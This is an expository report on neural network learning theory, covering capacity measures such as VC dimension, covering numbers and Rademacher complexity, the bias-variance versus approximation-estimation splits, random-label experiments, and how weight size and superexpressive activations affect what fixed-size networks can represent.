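# Weight size, capacity and variance in neural networks

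## What do capacity, variance and weight size mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training adjusts these numbers so that the function's outputs match a set of examples, in the hope that the outputs will also be right on new examples. Whether this works depends partly on the network's capacity, which is the range of functions it can produce with different weights and biases. A network with too little capacity may be unable to produce a good function for the task, but if it has too much, the training examples may not be enough to identify a good one.

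An engineer can increase a network's capacity by adding weights or by letting the existing weights take larger values. In 1996 the learning theorist Peter Bartlett argued that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network, and researchers still use both measures. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates analyses that limit the network's size from analyses that limit a norm of its weights. Norm-based analyses can stay informative even when the weights outnumber the training examples.

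### Networks and training

A feedforward network sends its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights A and adds a vector of biases b. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each coordinate:

f(x) = A_L σ( … σ(A₂ σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b_L

This report often uses two activations, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) and the sigmoid. The ReLU is max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Some nonlinearity is essential because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out, any number of layers without one collapses into a single matrix and a single bias.

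Four numbers describe a network's size. The depth L is the number of layers, the width W is the largest number of units in a layer, p is the total number of weights and biases, and the weight magnitude B is the largest absolute value of any weight or bias. For example, the function max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) is a ReLU network with one input, two hidden units and one output. It is 0 for negative x, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. The network has L = 2, W = 2, p = 7 (four weights and three biases, two of which are zero) and B = 1.

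The training sample consists of n pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output, or label. The standard theory assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. A loss function scores each prediction f(x), for instance by the squared error (y − f(x))², or by 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the whole distribution is the risk R(f), or test error, which nobody can compute exactly without knowing the distribution. The average loss over the sample is the training error, or empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the function with the lowest training error from a given class.

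Real training only approximates the exact ERM solution, because gradient descent may stop at a function whose training error is above the minimum. Jiao and colleagues count the excess as a separate optimisation error, which much of the classical theory sets to zero.

### Two ways to split the error

Let f̂ be the ERM solution, h the function in the class with the lowest risk, and g the best predictor of any kind, inside the class or outside it. For squared error, g(x) is the average label at input x. Then

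R(f̂) = R(g) + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(f̂) − R(h)]

The first term is noise, the error that even the best predictor makes because the same input can come with different labels. The second is the approximation error, the extra error from restricting the choice to predictors in the class, which more data cannot reduce. The last is the estimation error, the further error from choosing a predictor using a finite sample.

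*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) illustrates these terms with a numerical example. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and each label is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, regardless of the input. The best predictor always answers +1 and errs 10% of the time, so the noise is 0.1. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training point makes no training errors, so it is an ERM solution over the class of all step functions. It errs whenever the copied label and the true label disagree, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The class contains the constant +1, so the approximation error is zero, and the whole excess of 0.08 over the noise is estimation error. This error stays near 0.08 however large the sample is, because the class is rich enough to fit all the noise in the labels.

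The second split, into bias and variance, starts from a different thought experiment. Imagine drawing many training samples of size n and fitting a function to each. Let f̄(x) be the average of the resulting predictions at x. For squared error, the expected test error is

E(y − f̂(x))² = E(y − g(x))² + E(g(x) − f̄(x))² + E(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²

These terms are noise, bias (strictly, squared bias) and variance. Variance measures how much the fitted function changes from one training sample to another. Unlike estimation error, it does not compare the fitted function with the best function in the class.

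The two splits can divide the same total error in opposite ways. Suppose the average label is 10 at every input, with symmetric noise, and the class contains only the constant functions 8 and 12. ERM picks whichever is nearer the sample mean, so it picks each one on half of all training samples. Both constants are off by 2, so under squared loss the approximation error is 4 and the estimation error is 0. But the average prediction is 10, which is correct, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 4.

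Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out the general relation. They divide the expected estimation error into two parts, by way of the risk of the average predictor f̄:

- estimation variance = expected R(f̂) − R(f̄)
- estimation bias = R(f̄) − R(h)

For an exact ERM solution, the variance equals the estimation variance, and the bias equals the approximation error plus the estimation bias. The estimation bias can be negative, because an average of functions from the class may lie outside the class and have a lower error than any function in it. In the example of the two constants, the estimation bias is −4. The same can happen with neural networks, because the average of two networks of width W is in general a network of width 2W.

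Brown and Ali also showed the effect in a simulation. They drew 1,000 training sets of 100 points each from a noisy wave and fitted regression trees, which predict with step functions, at increasing depths. Beyond depth 6, the bias was zero but the approximation error was not. Their estimate of the approximation error is too high because they treated the best of the 1,000 fitted trees as the best in the class. The true value is still above zero, because a step function cannot match a smooth wave exactly.

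The two splits coincide for ordinary least squares, where Brown and Ali take the average fit to be the best linear fit. This may be one reason writers so often use "variance" for the second term of both. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report that statisticians call the estimation error the variance. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) labels the expected squared distance between the fitted predictor and the best one in the class "Variance". Brown and Ali collected more than a dozen publications that equate or blur the two splits, including a much-cited 1994 paper by Andrew Barron on neural networks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), however, calls the terms qualitatively similar but not the same.

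The looser usage matters when someone reads a theorem about estimation error as a theorem about variance. Under squared error, the variance of an ERM solution is at most the approximation error plus the expected estimation error, because the squared bias cannot be negative. A bound on the estimation error alone bounds the variance only if the approximation error is small or the class contains the averages of its own members.

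### Three measures of capacity

Capacity enters through the estimation error. Write R̂ for training error and split the estimation error into three differences:

R(f̂) − R(h) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(h)] + [R̂(h) − R(h)]

The middle difference is never positive, since f̂ has the lowest training error in the class. Each of the outer two is at most the largest gap between training error and test error for any function in the class. The estimation error is therefore at most twice this gap. It may be far less, and a large gap for some function in the class does not mean that ERM will choose that function.

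For a single function fixed in advance, the gap shrinks like 1/√n. ERM chooses its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate at once. Zhao gives the bound for a finite class of M classifiers: with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

√( [ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gaps are at most 2.3 percentage points for a class of 1,000 classifiers and at most 3.0 points for a class of a million. The bound grows slowly because it depends on M only through its logarithm. However, a network with real-valued weights represents infinitely many functions, so M must be replaced by another measure of richness. Threshold functions on a line illustrate the three standard measures. The threshold function with cut-off t outputs 1 for inputs at or above t and 0 for inputs below it.

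**VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points to which functions in the class can give every possible labelling. Other sets of the same size may not allow every labelling. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, since a cut-off below it gives 1 and a cut-off above it gives 0, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. On ten distinct points, they produce 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. A class containing only one constant classifier has VC dimension 0, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, because it cannot give even a single point both labels.

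**The covering number** at distance e is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within e of at least one of them. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. Both depend on how distance between functions is measured. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the distance between two threshold functions is the share of inputs on which they disagree. That share equals the distance between their cut-offs. At e = 0.1, cut-offs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are within 0.1 of all the others, and four would not be enough, so the covering number is 5 and the metric entropy is ln 5, about 1.6. The covering replaces an infinite class with a finite list, with an error of at most e. If distance instead means the largest disagreement at any single input, two different threshold functions are always 1 apart, so no finite list covers the class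 for any e below 1.

**Rademacher complexity** measures how well the class can match random noise. Each of the n sample points gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each function's score is the average over the points of its output times the sign. The complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all assignments of signs. (Some definitions use absolute values, or use the functions' losses in place of their outputs.) A threshold function outputs 1 to the right of its cut-off and 0 elsewhere, so only the signs to the right count towards its score. With two points, the four equally likely assignments give best sums of 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the complexity is 0.75/2 = 0.375. With 100 points it is about 0.075, and it keeps falling in proportion to 1/√n. If a class can produce every labelling, one of its functions always outputs 1 at exactly the points with positive signs, so the complexity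 is 0.5 for any n.

Adding more weights and making weights larger can affect these measures differently. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) describes an estimation error that scales roughly as √(capacity/n). It gives the capacity of linear classifiers on d features as d, the number of weights. For linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most r, trained on normalised data with the logistic loss (a smooth loss for classification), it gives the capacity as r², regardless of d.

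### Four ways to measure a weight matrix

"Large weights" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies a norm, which is a measure of size. Four matrix norms are common. We can use the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5) as an example.

| Norm | Calculation | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | largest absolute value of any entry | 5 |
| Largest row sum | the larger of 3 + 0 and 4 + 5 | 9 |
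| Frobenius norm | √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 | 7.07 |
| Spectral norm | greatest factor by which A lengthens a vector, √45 | 6.71 |

The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Here AᵀA has rows (25, −20) and (−20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is √45. A stretches the vector (−1, 1) by this factor, to (−3, 9). The largest row sum is also a stretching factor, for vectors measured by their largest coordinate in absolute value instead of their length. By this measure, the size of the same vector goes from 1 to 9.

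*Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) uses ‖A‖ with a subscript ∞ for the largest entry of A, while many textbooks on matrices use the same symbol for the largest row sum. For this A, these values are 5 and 9, and the difference can be much larger in a wide layer. The spectral norm can also differ greatly between matrices with the same largest entry. A W-by-W matrix with B on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm B, while one with every entry equal to B has spectral norm W times B. A cap on individual weights therefore still allows the other norms to vary widely, and the range grows with the width. Multiplying one chosen norm over all the layers gives the norm product K, a single number for the whole network.

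### The question

Ou and Bölcskei define each class of networks by its width, its depth and a bound B on the absolute value of the weights and biases. With width and depth fixed, raising B adds functions to the class and removes none. The noise does not change, and the approximation error can only fall or stay the same. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity can only rise or stay the same, but they only give upper bounds on the estimation error, which need not rise with them. ERM may also not use the larger weights that a higher B permits. How far, then, does the approximation error fall as B grows, and what happens to the estimation error and the variance?

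## Does the number of parameters measure capacity?

The number of parameters, p, is the easiest measure of capacity to obtain. It does not depend on the weights' values, so a bound on the estimation error that uses only p and the depth L holds however large the weights are. The VC dimension provides such a bound for ReLU classifiers, but for most modern networks the bound is too large to be useful.

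### From VC dimension to sample size

If a class of classifiers has VC dimension V, then, ignoring constants, V/ε² examples are enough for the ERM solution's error rate to be within ε of the lowest in the class, whatever the distribution of the data. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that for every V there is a class that needs this many examples with any learning method, even if the labels contain no noise.

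Fewer examples are enough if some classifier in the class makes no errors. According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), ERM then needs about V ln(1/ε)/ε examples, while the best possible methods need V/ε. For V = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 23,000 and 10,000 examples, compared with 100,000 without the zero-error assumption.

For many classes, the VC dimension V is close to the number of parameters p, and Gerbelot and colleagues give a simple reason. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a network with p weights can represent at most 2^(32p) functions. Labelling V points in every possible way takes 2^V functions, so V is at most 32p. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that without a limit on precision, classifiers based on sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension with the single parameter α.

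### The bound for ReLU networks

ReLU networks have a finite VC dimension even when their weights can be any real numbers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters and L layers is at most of order pL log p. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order pL log(p/L). The two bounds have the same order unless L is nearly as large as p.

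The upper bound rests on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise polynomial in its weights. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = w₃ max(w₁x, 0) + w₄ max(w₂x, 0)

At x = 1, the output is w₃w₁ + w₄w₂ if w₁ and w₂ are both positive, w₃w₁ if only w₁ is positive, w₄w₂ if only w₂ is positive, and 0 if neither is. The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the space of possible weights into four regions, and within each region the output is a single polynomial. The general proof repeats this division layer by layer.

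1. Fix m inputs and let the weights vary. For each input, the number entering a first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights, and its sign determines whether the unit is on or off.
2. Only a limited number of on/off patterns can occur. By a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren, N polynomials of degree at most D in q variables produce at most 2(2eND/q)^q combinations of signs, provided that N is at least q (here e is 2.718…). For example, 20 linear functions of two variables produce at most 5,911 of the million or so conceivable combinations.
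3. Each pattern corresponds to a region of weight space. Within a region, the numbers entering the second layer are polynomials of degree at most 2, and their signs divide the region further. Each later layer raises the degree by one and divides the regions again.
4. In each of the final regions, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most L for every one of the m inputs. The lemma then limits the number of labellings in each region. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives at most (11mL)^(pL) labellings, for any m of at least pL.

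There are 2^m possible labellings of m points. This number doubles with each extra point, while the bound (11mL)^(pL) grows only as a power of m, so the network cannot produce every labelling once m passes a value of order pL log p.

Weights near the input contribute more to this bound than weights near the output. A first-layer weight affects the division at every layer, so it appears in all L factors of the product, while a last-layer weight appears in only one. Bartlett and colleagues use this difference to give a sharper bound that replaces L with an average depth between 1 and L.

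The proof does not depend on the size of the weights, and limiting their size does not change the VC dimension of a ReLU network that classifies by the sign of its output. Multiplying every weight in an L-layer network by a positive number c, and every bias in layer k by c^k, multiplies the output by c^L. The sign stays the same, so the network classifies every input as before. A small enough c brings every weight and bias below any positive limit B in absolute value, so raising B adds no classifiers. It does add functions with larger or steeper outputs, which matter in regression and for any loss that depends on the size of the output.

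The lower bound comes from networks that store many labels in each weight. Each input encodes a pair (j, i), and the network outputs the i-th binary digit of a stored number a_j. For example, to give the four points with j = 1 the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, we set a₁ to 0.1011 in binary. If the network stores k numbers of m digits each, it can label km points in every possible way. The numbers take up only k weights, and the rest of the network reads the digits. The number of digits it can read from each stored number grows like L log(p/L), so the VC dimension can exceed p by about this factor.

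Other activations and architectures give different formulas. Networks of units that output only 0 or 1 have a VC dimension of order p log p at any depth. For sigmoid networks, Gerbelot and colleagues cite an upper bound of order p⁴. For transformers with inputs of length T, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives an upper bound of order pL log(Tp) and a nearly matching lower bound. This result is for a simplified form of attention in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring positions. For the usual softmax attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer of fixed size has a VC dimension at most of order T⁴.

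### An example with 11 million parameters

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Suppose we train a ReLU network with 11 million parameters and 18 layers to separate two groups of these classes. Leaving out constants and using logarithms to base 2, the VC bound is

pL log p = 11,000,000 × 18 × 23.4 ≈ 4.6 billion

This is about 93,000 times the number of training images. The corresponding bound on the estimation error, √(V/n), is about 300. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. In general, typical VC bounds become vacuous once pL log p exceeds n (Rakhlin, 2019, *Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*).

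Better constants would not solve the problem. With 11 million parameters and 18 layers, the network constructed by Bartlett and colleagues can store about 9.8 million numbers of 42 binary digits each, so it can label 410 million points in every possible way. That network is artificial and has millions of inputs. A real image classifier of the same size may have a much lower VC dimension, but a bound that uses only p and L must hold for both. Limiting the weights to 32 bits does not help much either, because it gives a bound of 32p, which is still 352 million.

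### Networks that fit random labels

Large networks often predict well although their VC bounds are vacuous. One possible explanation is that training can reach only a small part of what a network could represent, so its usable capacity is low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and training several standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows their results without regularisation such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

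| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, all four networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels,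 but AlexNet did not.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The same architecture, trained on the true labels without regularisation, reached a test accuracy of 59.80%, whereas guessing would give 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and one ReLU has its kink just before each projected input. Going along the line, one can then choose the slope after each kink so that the network's output matches the next label. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights. All the networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

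### What the random labels exclude

The gap between the small Inception network's training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The architecture, images, sample size and training procedure were the same. A valid bound on the gap that depends only on these has to be at least 90 points in both cases, so it cannot explain the smaller gap. This rules out the parameter count and the VC dimension as explanations, as well as the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which depends on the inputs but not on their labels. Low usable capacity cannot be the explanation either because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, it would have led to many training errors on the random labels.

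The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to test accuracy among networks of similar size. The network with the most parameters has a test accuracy 33 points below that of the small Inception network.

These results are consistent with the classical theory. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a very rich class may still work well on a narrower range of distributions, such as those of real photographs. The experiments do not explain why training on true labels leads to a good function when the same network could fit the data with a bad one. *Deep learning* (2021) proposes that training algorithms favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the norm-based bounds of the time explained their results, but fitting random labels does not by itself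 rule out bounds that use the trained weights, because those weights may differ between true and random labels.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that an old kind of bound already accounts for the results. If K bits are enough to describe the trained network in a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √( [K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

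For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a description of 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, limits the gap to 50 percentage points. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs a far longer description, since the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits of information, so its bound is above 100%. The bound can therefore distinguish networks with short descriptions from networks that fit random labels, and Wilson cites non-vacuous versions for models with billions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling such models simple, because description length depends on the code. The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but it does not explain why training on real data finds networks with short descriptions in that code.

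### When counting is useful

An engineer can calculate pL log p before training, without measuring any weights. Yang and colleagues consider this kind of analysis an important baseline even for research on norm-based bounds. The result is also informative when the network is small relative to the data. For a two-layer network with 1,000 parameters, pL log p is about 20,000. With 10 million examples, √(V/n) is then about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

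Counting parameters can also bound the total error when the weights have no size limit. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett et al., 1998) derives such a bound for regression by combining VC bounds with results on approximation error.

The number of parameters, p, is a good guide to how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-type language models on random data and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. The number of bits per parameter varies with the model and the task, but in both studies the total stored grew roughly in proportion to p. The small Inception network needed to store only about 0.1 bits per parameter to fit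 the random CIFAR-10 labels. These measurements do not show how much a network memorises when the labels follow a pattern. The test error can also fall as p grows past the point where the network fits the training data exactly, an effect known as double descent.

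## What can a network of fixed size do with larger weights?

Larger weights can have two effects on what a network with a fixed number of layers and units represents. They can make the output change more steeply between nearby inputs, which by itself adds little capacity. They can also store more information, because a larger number has room for more digits. This can give a single weight unlimited capacity if the activation function can retrieve what the weight stores.

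### Steeper functions

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. In a ReLU network, the first weight matrix multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm. Adding the bias leaves that distance unchanged, and the ReLU never increases it. The same holds at every later layer, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most K, here the product of the layers' spectral norms. For sigmoid networks, the bound is smaller by a factor of 4 for each hidden layer, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4.

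If no weight exceeds B in absolute value and no layer, including the input, has more than W units, each spectral norm is at most WB, so their product K is at most (WB)^L. Large weights allow a steep function but do not guarantee one. The network max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) has K = 2, but its steepest slope is 1. The network 1,000 max(x, 0) − 1,000 max(x, 0) has large weights but is zero everywhere.

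Suppose the output has to rise from 0 to 1 over a short interval of length s. Two ReLU units are enough:

f(x) = (1/s) max(x, 0) − (1/s) max(x − s, 0)

This near-step is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1/s until x = s, and stays at 1 from there on. For s = 0.001, the output weights are 1,000 and −1,000. For any two units whose hidden weights are at most 1 in absolute value, the slope is at most the sum of the output weights' absolute values, so a slope of 1/s requires at least one output weight of 1/(2s) or more in absolute value.

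The steepness can also be split across layers, because only the product K has to be at least 1/s. With hidden weights of 1/√s and output weights of ±1/√s, the network computes the same function, but its largest weight for s = 0.001 is only about 32. In a deeper network, ten successive multiplications by 2 give a factor of 1,024, so weights of 2 are enough.

A sigmoid unit with small weights is almost a straight line. Near zero, the sigmoid of z is

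1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …

If the input x lies between −1 and 1 and its weight is 0.1, the unit's output is nearly linear. It varies by about 0.05 and stays within 0.00002 of the line 1/2 + 0.1x/4. With a weight of 1,000, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of length 0.0044, so the unit is close to a step function.

Small hidden weights can produce a curve if the output weights are large enough. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) uses a standard way to approximate x² with a smooth activation. The method adds the activation's values at z₀ + 0.1x and z₀ − 0.1x, subtracts twice its value at z₀, and scales up the result. The straight-line parts cancel, leaving only the curvature. For the sigmoid, with z₀ at the point of greatest curvature, this gives x² to within 0.001 for x between −1 and 1, but the output weights are about 1,040.

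### One weight that stores many labels

A near-step, however steep, is close to a threshold function, and threshold functions have VC dimension 1. The sine function uses large weights differently. Consider the classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(wx), with w as their only parameter. Take the inputs x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01, x₃ = 0.001 and so on, so that x_i = 10^(−i), and choose any labels y_i of +1 or −1. Then set

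w = π (1 + Σ 10^i (1 − y_i)/2)

The factor (1 − y_i)/2 is 1 for a negative label and 0 for a positive one, so the sum adds 10^i for each negative label. For three points labelled +, − and +, the sum is 100 and w is 101π.

| Input x | wx | sin(wx) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1π | 0.309 | + |
| 0.01 | 1.01π | −0.031 | − |
| 0.001 | 0.101π | 0.312 | + |

To see why this always works, divide w·x_j by π. The result is 10^(−j) plus 10^(i−j) for every negative label y_i.

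- Negative labels with i greater than j contribute 10, 100 and so on. These are even numbers, so they add whole turns of 2π and leave the sine unchanged.
- If y_j itself is negative, it contributes exactly 1, which adds half a turn and reverses the sign.
- Everything else adds up to a positive number no larger than 0.111…, for which the sine is positive.

The sign of sin(w·x_j) is therefore y_j. The formula works for any number of points and any labels, so this class has infinite VC dimension even though it has only one parameter.

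The formula can give a very large w. If the tenth of ten points has a negative label, w is above 3 × 10¹⁰. A positive w could not be much smaller and still label that point correctly, because x₁₀ is 10^(−10) and sin(wx) stays positive until wx exceeds π.

A limit on w makes the capacity finite again. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and w is positive and at most T. As w rises from 0 to T, each input's label changes at most T/π times, so m inputs can receive at most 1 + mT/π labellings. For T = 1,000 and 12 inputs, this is about 3,820, fewer than the 4,096 possible labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 11. For T = 1,000,000, the same calculation gives at most 22. Capacity grows with the logarithm of T, or roughly with the number of digits in T.

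### Reading digits with ReLU units

The ReLU networks used to prove the lower bound on the VC dimension also store labels in the digits of their weights. Reading the digits takes several layers and is known as bit extraction. Take the stored binary number a = 0.1011 again. Its first digit is 1 if a is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so a near-step placed just below 1/2 outputs this digit. Doubling a and subtracting the digit gives 0.011, whose first digit is the second digit of a. Repeating these steps gives the digits of a in order: 1, 0, 1 and 1.

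The near-step must be very steep. The largest four-digit binary number that starts with 0 is 0.0111, and the smallest that starts with 1 is 0.1000. They differ by 1/16, so the output must rise from 0 to 1 over this distance, which takes a slope of at least 16. With 20 digits the slope must be at least about a million, and with 50 digits about 10¹⁵. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) likewise puts the Lipschitz constant needed to output the i-th binary digit at about 2^i. Real-valued inputs can also fall on the sloping part of a near-step, where the output is neither 0 nor 1. Vardi and colleagues allow the extraction to fail on a small share of inputs, and a smaller share requires larger weights.

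A narrow ReLU network can replace a wide one of depth L by using bit extraction. The narrow network packs all the outputs of a layer into a single number. For example, 100 outputs with 10 bits each make a number 1,000 bits long. It then extracts one output at a time, multiplies it by the appropriate weight and adds the result to a running total. With d inputs, the narrow network needs a width of 5d or 10, whichever is larger. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it has L times as many parameters as the original. But its weights grow exponentially with the original's width and depth.

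Vardi and colleagues also give a version in which no weight exceeds 2. ReLU networks can move a positive factor from one layer to another, so the new network divides the large weights by a constant and restores the factor through many extra layers that multiply by 2. This increases the number of parameters by a further factor of about WL. The total number of bits does not appear to fall, because the same information is spread over more weights. A deep network with a small B can therefore still have a large Lipschitz constant or store a large amount of information.

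### Why ordinary activations reach a limit

For a ReLU network of fixed size, the VC bound of order pL log p holds however large the weights are, so the network can extract only a limited number of digits. Fixed size also limits approximation. The graph of a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units has at most three straight pieces, so the output changes sign at most three times. The function sin(5πx) changes sign four times between 0 and 1, so any such network must be off by at least 1 at some peak or trough, whatever its weights.

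Yarotsky proved a general version of this for the sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and most other activations in practical use. For these activations, the architecture alone limits how often the output can change sign, so a network of fixed size cannot follow waves of ever higher frequency. In *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from known error rates that the worst-case error of ReLU networks of fixed depth falls to zero only if the width grows, even with unlimited weights.

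A periodic activation has no such limit. Multiplying the input of a sine unit by 1,000 makes it oscillate 1,000 times as often, without any extra units.

### Superexpressive activations

Yarotsky calls a set of activations superexpressive if a network of fixed size that uses them can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy when only its weights are changed. The size may depend on the number of inputs d, but not on the function or the accuracy.

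Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved in 1999 that such activations exist. Theirs is smooth, increasing, and levels off at 0 and 1 like an ordinary sigmoid. The proof starts from a list of functions of one variable that come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, such as all polynomials with rational coefficients. The activation joins these functions end to end along the number line, and the weights select the stretch containing the function needed. For several inputs, the proof uses Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which says that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable. The activation has no known simple formula.

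Yarotsky found much simpler examples, including the pair sine and arcsine. The idea is easiest to see with the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number:

1. Divide the input space into N small cells and use the floor function to compute the number n of the cell that contains the input.
2. Compute a_n = sin(wn), with w chosen so that a₁, …, a_N are rationally independent. This means that multiplying them by rational numbers and adding the results never gives zero, unless all the multipliers are zero.
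3. Multiply a_n by another weight s and keep only the fractional part.

As s varies over the real numbers, the N fractional parts come arbitrarily close to every possible list of N values between 0 and 1, so some value of s gives every cell almost exactly the right height. The single weight s sets all N heights, just as w set all the labels in the sine classifier. In the version without the floor function, Yarotsky uses a triangular wave, built from sine and arcsine, in a similar way.

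Yarotsky considers finding s infeasible in practice, even for fairly small N. With ten cells and a tolerance of 0.1, about one in ten million lists of heights is acceptable (0.2¹⁰), and with 100 cells the share is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Shijun Zhang, Zuowei Shen and Haizhao Yang later designed a single continuous activation with this property. It is a triangular wave for positive inputs and x/(1 + |x|) for negative ones. Their network has 11 hidden layers of width 36d(2d + 1) for d inputs, which is 360 units per layer for two inputs. *Approximation Rates and VC-Dimension Bounds for (P)ReLU MLP Mixture of Experts* (Kratsios, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks with a slightly more flexible version of this activation have infinite VC dimension at a fixed depth and width. The paper concludes that such networks do not generalise. This is too strong if it means that the networks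 must fail on every task, since infinite VC dimension only rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions. The result also assumes unlimited weights.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, avoid the search for s by using the Chinese remainder theorem. They give each cell a divisor that has no common factors with the others, and store the heights as the remainders when one large integer is divided by each divisor. For example, the integer 23 stores the heights 2, 3 and 2 for three cells with the divisors 3, 5 and 7. This gives an explicit formula for the weights of a five-layer network, but the integer can be far longer than necessary. For functions with a bounded slope, their upper bound on its length in bits is of order ε^(−2d) log(1/ε), where ε is the largest permitted error.

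### Trading width for weight size

Li and colleagues worked out how much larger the weights must be to make up for a smaller width. They consider functions on the unit cube that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^α, with α between 0 and 1. This is called Hölder smoothness α, and α = 1 means that the slope is at most 1. Their activation is a triangular wave for positive inputs and 2^x − 1 for negative ones. At a fixed depth, the smallest worst-case error, averaged over the inputs, is of order

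[W² ln(eWB)]^(−α/d)

where e is 2.718…. No activation with a bounded slope can achieve a better order.

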